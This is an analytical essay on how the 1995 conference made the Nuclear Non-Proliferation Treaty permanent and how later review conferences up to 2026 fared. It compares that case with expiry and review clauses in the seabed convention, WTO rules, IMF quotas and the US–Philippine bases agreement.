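American lobbying intensified during the conference. Senior State Department officials for the Middle East, South Asia, Latin America, Africa and East Asia travelled to New York to talk to delegates from their regions. President Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and Mexico. Shortly before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had mentioned the American aid package that had just rescued Mexico's economy. John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, said of the extension: "This is not one we'll forget about."

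Dhanapala remembered Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, a prominent advocate of disarmament, as "unusually subdued" in New York. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, had his own plan for renewable 25-year terms. He resigned in the last week after his government dropped its opposition, a change he attributed to outside pressure. Former negotiators told Onderco and Nuti that the White House had asked Mexico's leader to silence the head of the Mexican delegation and Venezuela's leader to remove the head of the Venezuelan one.

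The Non-Aligned Movement might have organised an alternative. Its ministers met at Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, but could not agree on a common position, partly because South Africa and Benin supported indefinite extension. Rauf and Johnson think rolling 25-year periods might have attracted much wider support if the movement's leaders had proposed them months earlier.

### South Africa's yardstick and Dhanapala's package

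South Africa had built nuclear weapons under apartheid, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, so its opinion had unusual weight. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported indefinite extension in principle but proposed a stronger review process and a declaration of principles as a "yardstick" for judging whether states kept their promises. These proposals gave governments that disliked Canada's text, which included neither, a reason to accept permanence.

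Participants still disagree about where the idea came from. Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian diplomat, recalled working it out with the South African diplomat Peter Goosen in talks that began at a non-governmental meeting on non-proliferation in England. Abdul Minty, who led South Africa's internal debate, said that the idea came from that debate and that South Africa's diplomats had no authority to discuss it with Canada. If Jurschewsky is right, Canada helped to write the concession that made unconditional extension acceptable while also collecting signatures for that extension.

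From the second week, Dhanapala brought 25 delegations together for private consultations. He personally favoured rolling 25-year periods, according to the summary in Onderco and Nuti, but could see that indefinite extension had enough votes to pass. He thought a divided vote would weaken the treaty, so he split South Africa's ideas into two decisions and drafted a third on extension.

His wording helped opponents accept a result they did not support. A draft of 7 May had the conference decide "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. He removed "by consensus" because some delegations wanted to distinguish agreeing that a majority existed from agreeing with the majority. In the final version, the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists" among the parties for this, which a government could accept as a count of other states' opinions.

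The package nearly failed on 9 May, when 14 Arab states introduced a resolution naming Israel, which had unsafeguarded nuclear facilities and had not joined the treaty. The United States would not accept a text that singled out Israel, and Egypt refused to sponsor a resolution that didn't name it, so the treaty's depositaries, Russia, Britain and the United States, sponsored a compromise calling on all states in the Middle East to join "without exception".

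Egypt had only one vote among 178 under Article X(2), and it knew that it could not prevent indefinite extension. But the United States and Dhanapala both wanted to avoid a vote, so Egypt's ability to spoil the appearance of unity gave it leverage. It insisted that the conference vote on both the extension and the Middle East resolution or on neither.

On 11 May, after a last objection from Iran delayed the meeting, the conference adopted the three decisions and then the resolution without a vote. Several delegations then explained their objections, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Malaysia said there was no consensus for indefinite extension. Nigeria could not support it but would not block the majority. Syria could not agree to it while Israel remained outside the treaty, and Egypt had preferred a definite period. Some historians, including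 Craig and colleagues, describe the decision as a consensus, which makes it sound more unanimous than it was.

### What the other states received

The texts of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) contain three things for the states without nuclear weapons:

1. *A stronger review process.* Review conferences would continue every five years, with a preparatory meeting of about ten working days in each of the three years before, and a fourth if necessary. The preparatory meetings would deal with substance as well as procedure. Each review conference would look for further steps as well as judging the past five years.
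2. *Principles and objectives.* The parties called for a test-ban treaty by 1996, immediate negotiations on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. They also agreed to consider further security assurances, possibly in a binding treaty. The document asks something of other states too, including tighter conditions on nuclear exports.
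3. *The Middle East resolution.* It called for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and asked all parties, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to make their "utmost efforts" to help establish it.

Only the test-ban treaty had a deadline. Malaysia complained that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to set specific disarmament objectives with dates. The conference also failed to agree on a final declaration reviewing the past five years, mostly because of disputes over disarmament. Rauf and Johnson report that Britain and France in particular seemed satisfied with having made the treaty permanent and reluctant to compromise further.

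Article X(2) made the extension decision legally binding on all parties, including those that had opposed it. Dhanapala described the decisions on reviews and principles as politically binding, meaning that a state that ignored them would damage trust in the treaty but would not release any party from it. The Middle East resolution had no more legal force than these decisions. Article VI now bound all parties permanently but still set no deadline.

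The text of the extension decision does not support Iran's description of the result as a "conditional indefinite extension". The preamble mentions the other two decisions, but the operative sentence gives the existence of a majority as its only reason, and nothing in the decision provides for the treaty to end if a promise is broken. The nuclear-weapon states even had the three decisions listed on separate lines so that none would seem to depend on another. China, itself a nuclear-weapon state, said that the extension should not be interpreted as perpetuating the privilege, but its delegate could point only to the duty to pursue disarmament, not to a date on which the privilege would end.

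### Was it American dominance?

Craig and colleagues argue that the end of the Cold War decided the outcome. As the only remaining superpower, the United States had more reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because only those weapons would let a weaker state resist its conventional forces. It could also press other governments more freely, because they could no longer threaten to move closer to Moscow. Marín-Bosch compared the change to a move from the stadium of the Cold War to a new one: "Now we are playing in Yankee Stadium." In Craig and colleagues' account, the package mainly saved face for the losing side.

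The treatment of Mexico and Venezuela and the weakness of the package fit this account well, and the participants' recollections also support it. Before the conference, the Western delegations had concentrated on votes and prepared no package of concessions. The nuclear-weapon states could accept the principles because these contained nothing they had ruled out, such as a timetable for disarmament. American officials had been willing to consider binding security assurances but never had to offer them, so they were not bargaining under much pressure.

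The argument is weaker where it contrasts 1995 with the 1960s. Craig and colleagues stress that the United States achieved what both superpowers together had failed to achieve during the original negotiations. But in 1968 the superpowers needed Italy and West Germany to sign a new treaty, and either could refuse. In 1995 the supporters of permanence needed the support of 90 of the 178 existing parties, and the decision would bind the rest. In this respect, the 1995 task would have been easier even if the balance of power had not changed.

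Italy had also changed its view of the danger, telling the conference that the main threat was now the spread of nuclear weapons to more states and possibly to terrorists, rather than the superpowers' arms race. Craig and colleagues count this change as an effect of American predominance, since the end of the Cold War made a nuclear option less useful to Italy. That may be true, but it means Italy wanted a permanent treaty for its own reasons, not because it gave in to pressure. Egypt is harder for them to explain, because the United States appealed directly to President Mubarak and still could not get his delegation to sponsor a text that omitted Israel.

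### Or persuasion and a shared interest?

*Networked Nonproliferation*, by the political scientist Michal Onderco, gives the fullest version of the rival explanation, which puts more weight on America's network of allies and partners. They made the case to governments that the United States could not easily persuade alone. Onderco does not deny that there was arm-twisting, but he argues in the introduction to Onderco and Nuti that the leading powers also made significant concessions, based on ideas from outside their circle.

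The evidence for the network is good. Canada ran the list of sponsors and formed a group of supporters that spanned several regional blocs and included Cameroon, Fiji, Honduras and Singapore. The programme whose meeting had brought Jurschewsky and Goosen together had spent years introducing diplomats from opposing camps. Its chairman, Ben Sanders, helped Dhanapala draft the extension decision. South Africa kept the Non-Aligned Movement from uniting against permanence, and the movement's members could not easily accuse Nelson Mandela's government of serving the nuclear powers.

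South Africa's motives are difficult to separate, however. It wanted American investment and aid, and it also had reason to want other countries bound by the treaty because it had given up its own nuclear weapons. One of its delegates asked how a country could avoid seeming to have caved in to Washington when its own interests led it to the same position.

Shared interest probably explains more of the votes than pressure or skilled diplomacy. Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons gives up the option to acquire them, but so do its neighbours, and most governments valued that protection. Rauf and Johnson found that many had already decided to support indefinite extension for their own reasons, and that the constant diplomatic appeals irritated them. They also think the nuclear-weapon states underestimated this support and pressed too hard. Even the states that proposed extending the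 treaty in rolling periods wanted it to continue by default.

This weakened the leverage the 25-year term was supposed to provide. Threatening to let the treaty end would have worked only if the non-nuclear states could plausibly have preferred no treaty to a permanent one, and few could. The nuclear-weapon states wanted the NPT badly, but they had less to lose, since they would at least have kept their weapons. In that respect they were like the holder in the invented example that could manage without a treaty.

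Both sets of witnesses should be treated with some caution. Of the eight former officials and advisers at Onderco's meeting, seven came from countries that had supported indefinite extension, and the eighth was Egyptian. No one from Mexico, Indonesia or Venezuela took part. Craig and colleagues draw heavily on diplomats such as Marín-Bosch and Taylhardat, who had lost and had reason to blame pressure. Still, the accounts differ more over how much events mattered than over what happened. A shared interest made a majority for permanence likely, though in January its supporters still lacked the votes. Pressure seems to have mattered most on the few governments that could have led a serious campaign for fixed periods. South Africa and Dhanapala then gave the remaining opponents a way to let the decision pass.

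The voting rule helped limit what supporters of permanent extension had to concede. Article X(2) required only a simple majority, so they could win over states one at a time and didn't need the votes of the most demanding ones. A two-thirds rule would have required 119 of the 178 parties, eight more than ever signed Canada's list, and Egypt, Indonesia and Mexico could then have asked for more in return for their votes.

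## What the 1995 decision did to later bargaining, 1995 to 2026

China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May 1995, four days after the conference made the NPT permanent. In June France announced that it would resume testing, and it did in September. The principles in the 1995 package called for "utmost restraint" on testing by the five nuclear-weapon states until a test-ban treaty was in force. Critics of the extension therefore had early reason to think the five would do as they liked once they no longer needed other states' votes. But in 1996 both countries signed the test ban, which was the only promise in the package with a deadline.

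The strengthened review process also started badly. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), the nuclear-weapon states seemed to regret agreeing to so much in 1995, and resisted any mechanism that others could use to press them to disarm. At the 1998 preparatory meeting, the parties could not agree even on rules of procedure for the 2000 conference. The immediate cause was a quarrel between the United States and Egypt over the status of the Middle East resolution, though the institute doubts that the parties would have agreed on disarmament either. The parties saved the 1999 meeting by leaving substantive issues out of its report and annexing the chairman's two drafts and 38 other proposals.

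### Two agreements and four failures

| Review conference | Agreed outcome? | Main commitments, or the dispute that blocked them |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Standing of the 2000 commitments, the Middle East, Iran |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan and a conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2015 | No | A date for the Middle East conference |
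| 2022 (postponed from 2020) | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it |

In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They had accepted nothing as strong while the treaty still had an end date, which suggests that permanence did not take away all the other states' leverage. But they did not keep every commitment. One of the thirteen steps agreed that year called for preserving the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

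By 2005 the United States no longer wanted the conference to judge it by the steps agreed in 2000. Egypt insisted on the Middle East resolution, and Iran resisted criticism of its nuclear programme. Delegates spent much of the four-week conference arguing about the agenda.

The parties did better in 2010, partly because they limited what they had to agree on. They adopted the action plan by consensus, but the president issued the review of the previous five years on his own responsibility, according to a note to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The 2010 agreement also called for a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference never took place, and in 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected a draft that set a new date for it.

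Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In May 2026 the issue was Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026), for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the American delegation insisted on a sentence permanently ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward.

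The draft final document had already lost most of its content on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about a great deal but worked together to remove specific commitments. The first draft said that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version omitted this principle, along with language on no first use and on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the agreed document would have placed few new obligations on the five.

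### One state can stop the document but not the treaty

Under their rules of procedure, NPT review conferences must make every effort to reach consensus and may decide by majority vote if they fail, but the parties avoid voting on final documents. In 1985, for example, the non-aligned and neutral states had drafted two resolutions, one for a moratorium on nuclear tests and one for a freeze on nuclear arms, but agreed to print them in the final document instead of putting them to a vote (Reaching Critical Will, *History of the NPT 1975-1995*). Avoiding votes makes some sense, because a final document contains political commitments, and a nuclear-weapon state that had voted against the document would feel free to ignore them.

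In practice, each of the 191 parties can veto the final document. This veto is not a privilege, because every party has it, and Iran could use it in 2026 as effectively as the United States had in 2015. But no party can use the veto to suspend the treaty or release anyone from it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters after the 2026 conference that the legal obligations remained.

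When a conference fails, the treaty therefore stays as it is, with no new commitments. This was also true before 1995, but a dissatisfied state could then look ahead to a vote on the treaty's future that no single party could block. Since 1995, a failed conference has led only to another one, and the next is due in 2031. Diplomats do worry about repeated failure. BASIC's *The False Binary* (2026) quotes Finland's ambassador Viinanen, who warned that it could become "detrimental for the credibility of the treaty". That is probably right, but a gradual loss of credibility gives a nuclear-weapon state no deadline for offering something.

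Even the least contentious part of the 2026 draft, the section on the review process, was not adopted. It would have set aside time at the next conference to discuss the nuclear-weapon states' reports on what they had done face to face. When the full text failed, the United States proposed adopting that section separately, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

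### What became of the 1995 promises

Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, on time, but it is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and all three have tested weapons since the treaty opened for signature. The ban has had some effect, since none of the five nuclear-weapon states announced a test explosion between 1996 and the 2026 conference, though the United States accuses China of a secret one in 2020. At that conference the United States tried to remove support for the treaty from the draft, but the large majority that favours the treaty kept that language in.

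The promised talks on ending production of fissile material for weapons were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus and includes states outside the NPT. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and produced no treaty. Pakistan later became the main obstacle, because a ban on new production would leave India with a larger stock than Pakistan.

The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s to just over 12,000. Kimball's *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar* credits American and Russian agreements with much of this and counts them as partial fulfilment of Article VI. But New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries now have no binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, as the president of the UN General Assembly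 noted in Islands Business' *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats* (2026). The United States wants talks among all five nuclear-weapon states. China's delegate said in April that China had no interest in them and accused Washington of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others.

After the 2015 review conference failed, Arab states took the proposal for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could decide. The Assembly voted in 2018 to start a separate conference, which first met in 2019. Israel, the only state in the region believed to have nuclear weapons, did not attend.

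Three of these four promises needed the cooperation of states that had never joined the NPT, which limits what a second vote on the treaty's future could have achieved. Such a vote might have led the United States to press Israel or Pakistan, but neither had anything to lose under a treaty it did not belong to. The nuclear-weapon states were also responsible for some of the failures. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and the United States and Russia let New START expire.

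### A ban that the nuclear powers did not join

Some of the dissatisfied states looked for a forum where the nuclear-weapon states could not stop them. The General Assembly called a conference that could decide by majority vote, and in July 2017 it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

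It also contains the kind of deadline that the non-nuclear states failed to get in 1995. A nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed, but must destroy its weapons under a plan with a time limit. The parties have set that limit at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. The deadline applies only to states that join, and none of the world's nine nuclear-armed states has done so, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

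By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a small majority of the world's countries. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). The declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Every government that would have vetoed that phrase was outside the treaty, so the contrast with the NPT conference in May is weak evidence of a difference in diplomatic skill.

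NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* records opponents' argument that the prohibition treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT. So far there is little sign of this. The new treaty's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of the disarmament and non-proliferation regime, and its supporters have stayed in the NPT. The last draft of the May 2026 document mentioned the prohibition treaty, but the document failed for other reasons.

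### How much leverage did the end date give?

On one view, the 1995 decision removed the only deadline the nuclear-weapon states feared. They had needed 90 votes for the extension, and the United States, France and Britain softened their positions on the test ban before the conference. The nuclear-weapon states have not made similar concessions before any later review conference. Attendance also fell, from 175 of 178 parties in 1995 to about 130 of 191 in 2026, although the United States had worked hard to get parties to attend in 1995.

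The other judgement is that permanence kept a useful treaty alive, and that a lapse would have freed would-be proliferators first. The law supports the second claim, since a lapse would have released the other parties from their promises without disarming the five. It would also have ended most inspections, because the standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. The record of withdrawals also supports the claim, since no state has left in protest at the slow pace of disarmament. By the 2026 conference, only North Korea had announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and it tested a bomb three years later.

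The years before 1990 count against the first judgement. The treaty had an end date then, yet the world's nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970 to their peak in the mid-1980s. At the 1975 review conference the parties expressed serious concern that the arms race had "continued unabated", and in 1985 an overwhelming majority regretted the lack of concrete progress, according to Reaching Critical Will. The large reductions began with the American-Soviet treaties of 1987 and 1991, which the end of the Cold War explains much better than a vote due in 1995. The next big agreement, New START, came in 2010, fifteen years after the NPT's end date was removed. Cuts have followed relations between Washington and Moscow more closely than the NPT's schedule.

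This evidence is less damaging than it looks, because a deadline twenty years away should not be expected to change much. The last two or three years before the vote are a fairer test, and the concessions in those years were real but small. Government papers from that period would help to settle how much the vote mattered. The end date had some force if American, French and British officials changed their positions on testing mainly to win votes in New York, but very little if they had already decided to change for other reasons. Papers from governments that had once considered building a bomb would also help, by showing whether any of them had planned what to do if the treaty expired.

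The two judgements also tend to compare permanence with different alternatives. Hardly anyone in 1995 proposed letting the treaty lapse. The main alternative to permanence was Indonesia's plan for 25-year periods that renewed by default. Under that plan the treaty would almost certainly have survived its first renewal, in 2020, so permanence was not necessary to keep it in force. But the plan would not have preserved the leverage of 1995 either. In 1995, supporters of extension needed 90 votes. Under Indonesia's plan, opponents would have needed 96 of today's 191 parties to vote against renewal, and the nuclear-weapon states would not have had to act unless the opposition approached that number. Nearly all of the prohibition treaty's 101 parties and signatories also belong to the NPT, so on paper they might have had the votes, but they have shown no wish to end the NPT. Preserving the leverage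 of 1995 would have required a rule that ended the treaty unless a majority renewed it, which would have carried a real risk of losing the treaty.

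## Seabed, trade, money, bases and Iran: clauses that came due between 1991 and 2025

Other treaties combine dates, defaults and voting rules in different ways. This section compares six of their clauses with the UN Charter and the NPT. One would have allowed a large majority of states to impose new rules on a great power. Two require regular reviews but set no end date. The other three gave a right that was due to end after a fixed number of years.

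### A review that could have bound the United States

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put mining of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, under a new International Seabed Authority. Article 155 called for a conference to review the mining system fifteen years after commercial production began. The conference would first try to reach consensus. If it had not agreed after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments during the next twelve months. The amendments would bind every party one year after three-quarters had ratified them.

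Unlike Article 109 of the UN Charter, Article 155 gave no state a veto at any stage. A mining country that disliked the new terms could only leave the convention, though it would have had at least 21 years' warning from the start of production. That total includes the fifteen years, the five years of talks and the final year, not counting time for votes and ratifications. Article 155 also protected rights under existing contracts.

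The United States objected anyway, and in January 1982 President Reagan insisted that no amendment should take effect for the United States without its approval, including the Senate's. That spring, according to a United Nations record of the debate, a group of delegations proposed that amendments from the review conference enter into force only after all parties had ratified them, which would have given every party a veto. The final text kept the three-quarters rule. On 30 April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and the United States voted against it.

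By November 1993 enough states had ratified the convention for it to enter into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, and most of the industrial states with the money and technology for seabed mining had not joined. To bring the industrial states in, the General Assembly adopted a second agreement on 28 July 1994, by 121 votes to none with 7 abstentions. Under section 4 of that agreement, in the copy at ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the main provisions on the review conference "shall not apply". Instead, the Authority's Assembly may review the mining system at any time if the Authority's Council recommends it. Article 2, in NUS Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), gives the new agreement priority over the convention's seabed rules where they conflict.

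The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) applied provisionally from 16 November 1994. The convention entered into force the same day, so the three-quarters review never operated.

Amendments to the seabed rules still bind every party once three-quarters have ratified them. But the Authority's 36-member Council must first approve them by consensus, so any one member can block them. The 1994 agreement also reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force, which was the United States. Like the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967, this wording fixes the holder permanently, even if another economy grows larger.

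The United States had thus secured a veto over future changes if it joined, but it never did. It signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, according to the list of participants in the United Nations treaty series (1994), and took part in the Authority as a provisional member. The agreement allowed this until 16 November 1998 at the latest, and American membership ended then because the Senate had not approved the convention. The full Senate has never voted on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining the international seabed without the Authority's permission.

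This case only partly supports the conclusion that no great power will accept a review that can bind it. Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and Britain all joined between 1994 and 1997, after the 1994 agreement had removed the review clause. But that agreement also removed other provisions that industrial states disliked, such as compulsory technology transfers, so the review may not have been decisive for any of these six. Removing it was not enough to win over the US Senate. The review was also a distant prospect, since the fifteen years would have started with commercial production, which nobody had begun under the Authority by the end of 2025.

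### A shipping exemption that members review and cannot end

The Jones Act, part of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be built in the United States. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against favouring domestic products would normally forbid this. Paragraph 3 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994 (GATT 1994), the WTO's main agreement on goods, exempts mandatory laws of this kind if a member enacted them before it joined the original GATT of 1947. The wording is general, but only the United States uses the exemption.

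The WTO's ministers had to review the exemption within five years of the organisation's start in 1995, and must review it every two years after that "for as long as the exemption is in force", according to the text reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Explanatory Notes Clause in Contracts*. The review examines whether the conditions that created the need for the exemption still exist. The first began in 1999, and the timetable implies about fourteen reviews by the end of 2025.

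Paragraph 3 specifies no consequence if members decide that the conditions no longer exist. The WTO normally acts by consensus, and an amendment that changes members' rights normally binds only those that accept it. The exemption therefore continues until the United States gives it up.

The Jones Act's exemption from GATT rules has two restraints, both weak. First, Congress can renew or soften the law, but if it makes the law conflict more with GATT rules than before, the law "will no longer qualify for coverage". Second, other members may restrict American-built ships in proportion after notifying the WTO, but that is not much of a threat because American yards sell few large commercial ships abroad.

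At the WTO's General Council in December 2025, China and South Korea called for the exemption to end (Kanth 2025, *WTO*, Third World Network). The European Union, Norway and Japan did not join them, although the EU had earlier said that the Jones Act "no longer serves a legitimate purpose in today's global economy". A participant told Kanth that the United States seemed unworried, and under these rules it had little reason to worry.

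The same meeting dealt with a rule that, unlike the shipping exemption, lapses unless members renew it. When the WTO began, its members agreed not to bring "non-violation" complaints about intellectual property for five years. In these complaints, a government says that it has lost an expected benefit although nobody has broken the agreement. Members have extended this moratorium ever since. Colombia asked for another extension, and the United States, Switzerland and Thailand appeared to have blocked it, which left the matter to a ministerial conference in March 2026. A single objection can therefore end the moratorium, whereas it would preserve the shipping exemption.

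### The IMF reviews its quotas and the veto stays

A member's quota at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) determines how much it must pay in and most of its votes. In 1944, the founders assigned the United States 31 percent of the quotas and required a review of all quotas every five years. Any change needed four-fifths of the votes and the consent of the member concerned, according to the original articles at govinfo. A country with more than 20 percent of the votes could therefore block a change by itself.

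An amendment that the IMF drafted in 1968, reproduced in New Zealand Legislation (1968), raised the majority required for changes after a general review to 85 percent. The six members of the European Community wanted this so that they could block changes together. In the long run it helped the United States more, because the American share was shrinking. A bill before President Ford in October 1976 would lower the country's share of quotas from 22.93 to 21.53 percent, according to the White House file *H.R. 13955* (Cannon, 1976). Its share of the votes was 17.02 percent before a round of reforms that began in 2006, 16.73 percent after the 2008 reform and 16.48 percent under the one agreed in 2010 (Astrid, 2010). Because an 85 percent threshold lets any member with more than 15 percent of the votes block a change, the United States has kept a veto that it would have lost long ago under the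 four-fifths rule.

The United States now has 17.42 percent of the quotas and 16.49 percent of the votes, according to Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026). Changing a member's quota also still requires that member's consent, under the articles as printed in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985). Amending the articles takes the same majority of votes, from at least three-fifths of the members, according to an IMF table of special majorities. The United States can therefore also block changes to the voting rule that gives it a veto.

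The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says the United States chose to let its share shrink, making room for new members and reducing its financial commitment while protecting its veto. China has much stronger grounds for complaint, because its share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, but it has about 6 percent of the votes.

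If China's share of the votes rose to 17.7 percent and every other member's share fell in proportion, the American share would drop to about 14.4 percent. The United States would lose its veto and China would gain one. A redistribution based only on the size of economies would not have this effect, because the United States also has a smaller share of the votes than of the world economy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the formula, and the United States can block any result it dislikes.

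The IMF's fourteenth quota review ended in 2010 with a reform that would trim the American share slightly but keep the veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015). Congress did not approve it until December 2015. In the fifteenth review, American opposition blocked a redistribution of votes that most members supported, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019). The members instead extended a borrowing arrangement, which maintained the IMF's lending capacity without changing anyone's votes.

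The sixteenth review ended in December 2023 with an agreement to raise every quota by the same 50 percent, which would hardly change the shares. Even this increase has stalled, because it cannot take effect until members with 85 percent of the quotas have consented in writing, under the rules in the IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* (2023). By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). If every member except the United States consented, the total would be about 82.6 percent, still short of the threshold. The first deadline was November 2024, and the IMF's board has extended it several times. In May 2026, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) announced another six-month extension, to 15 November 2026.

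The obstacle here is Congress, not a decision by the American government to use its veto. Both the Biden and the Trump administrations asked Congress to authorise the increase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). The journalist David Lawder reported that the spending bill passed in March 2026 left it out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still supports a well-funded IMF but said in October that it has sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). A country whose legislature must approve any change can keep its privilege simply because the legislature is busy.

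The next review is due by the end of 2028. In April, the IMF (2026) published principles for that review and later ones, which call for quotas that better reflect the world economy while "avoiding excessive change" in any single review. The members have agreed to work on a new quota formula but have not yet settled on one. Outside the IMF, China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China has 26.4 percent of the votes there, and major decisions need three-quarters, so it has a blocking share of its own.

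### The American bases in the Philippines

A 1947 agreement let the United States keep military bases in the Philippines for 99 years. In 1966 the two governments cut the remaining term to 25 years, ending on 16 September 1991. From that date, unless they extended the agreement, either government could end it by giving a year's notice, so the bases would not close automatically when the term ended.

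The Philippine constitution of 1987 made the date much firmer by requiring a Senate-approved treaty for foreign bases to stay after the agreement expired in 1991. Approval required 16 votes, two-thirds of the Senate's 24 seats. Only 23 senators were sitting in 1991, so any eight could block a new treaty.

President Corazon Aquino's government signed a treaty with the United States on 27 August 1991. The Americans would give up Clark Air Base, which the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had covered in ash that June, but keep the naval base at Subic Bay for ten more years. On 16 September, the day the old bases agreement expired, the Philippine Senate rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11, leaving it five votes short of the 16 it needed.

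The two governments then discussed a three-year withdrawal but could not agree on terms. In December the Philippines told the Americans to leave within a year. The last of them left Subic Bay on 24 November 1992, fourteen months after the term ended. The withdrawal therefore followed the treaty fairly closely, including its rule on notice.

The United States could not have kept the bases by refusing to agree, because its right to them would end without a new agreement. The bases also depended on the host country's cooperation, as the Mixed Courts in Egypt had. But the Americans needed the bases less than they had in 1981, so they had less reason to resist the clause. The Cold War was ending, and they had already decided to abandon Clark.

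American forces came back under different rules. A 2014 agreement lets them use Philippine military sites, nine by 2023, while the Philippines keeps ownership. The government in Manila treated it as an executive agreement that did not need the Philippine Senate's approval, and the country's Supreme Court accepted that in January 2016. The agreement had a first term of ten years and continues automatically after that unless one side gives a year's notice to end it. When the ten years ended in 2024, the forces stayed without anyone having to vote.

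### Special trade rules against China

When China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, it accepted terms that let the other members treat its exports less favourably than anyone else's for a limited time. All the other members held these privileges, and China, a rising power, had an interest in when they ended.

Section 16 of China's accession protocol allowed members to restrict Chinese goods alone if a surge of imports disrupted their markets. Ordinary emergency restrictions generally apply to imports from every country and require proof of serious injury, which is harder to show than market disruption. President Obama used section 16 in September 2009 to put extra tariffs on Chinese tyres for three years, starting at 35 percent.

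The section ended as scheduled on 11 December 2013, twelve years after China's accession, without dispute. It helped that the expiry date applied to the whole section. American law had copied the time limit, so by then US officials had no domestic authority to open a new case either.

Section 15 ended less clearly. It dealt with dumping, which in trade law means exporting goods for less than their normal value, usually based on prices in the exporter's home market. Unless Chinese producers could clearly show that market conditions prevailed in their industry, Section 15 let investigators disregard Chinese prices and costs and use those from another country, which often led to higher duties.

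Subparagraph (a)(ii), which covered producers that could not show this, was to expire fifteen years after accession, on 11 December 2016. The rest of paragraph (a) had no expiry date, and its opening sentence still mentions both the use of Chinese prices and the alternative method.

China argued that every member now had to use Chinese prices. The United States and the European Union replied that the surviving words, together with the general rules on dumping, still allowed them to reject prices that the Chinese state had distorted. China began WTO cases against both on 12 December 2016, and the case against the EU went to a panel. In June 2019 China asked the panel to suspend its work, reportedly because the panel's confidential draft had gone against China. WTO rules end a panel's authority after twelve months of suspension, so the case lapsed in June 2020 without a ruling on what the clause's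 expiry had changed.

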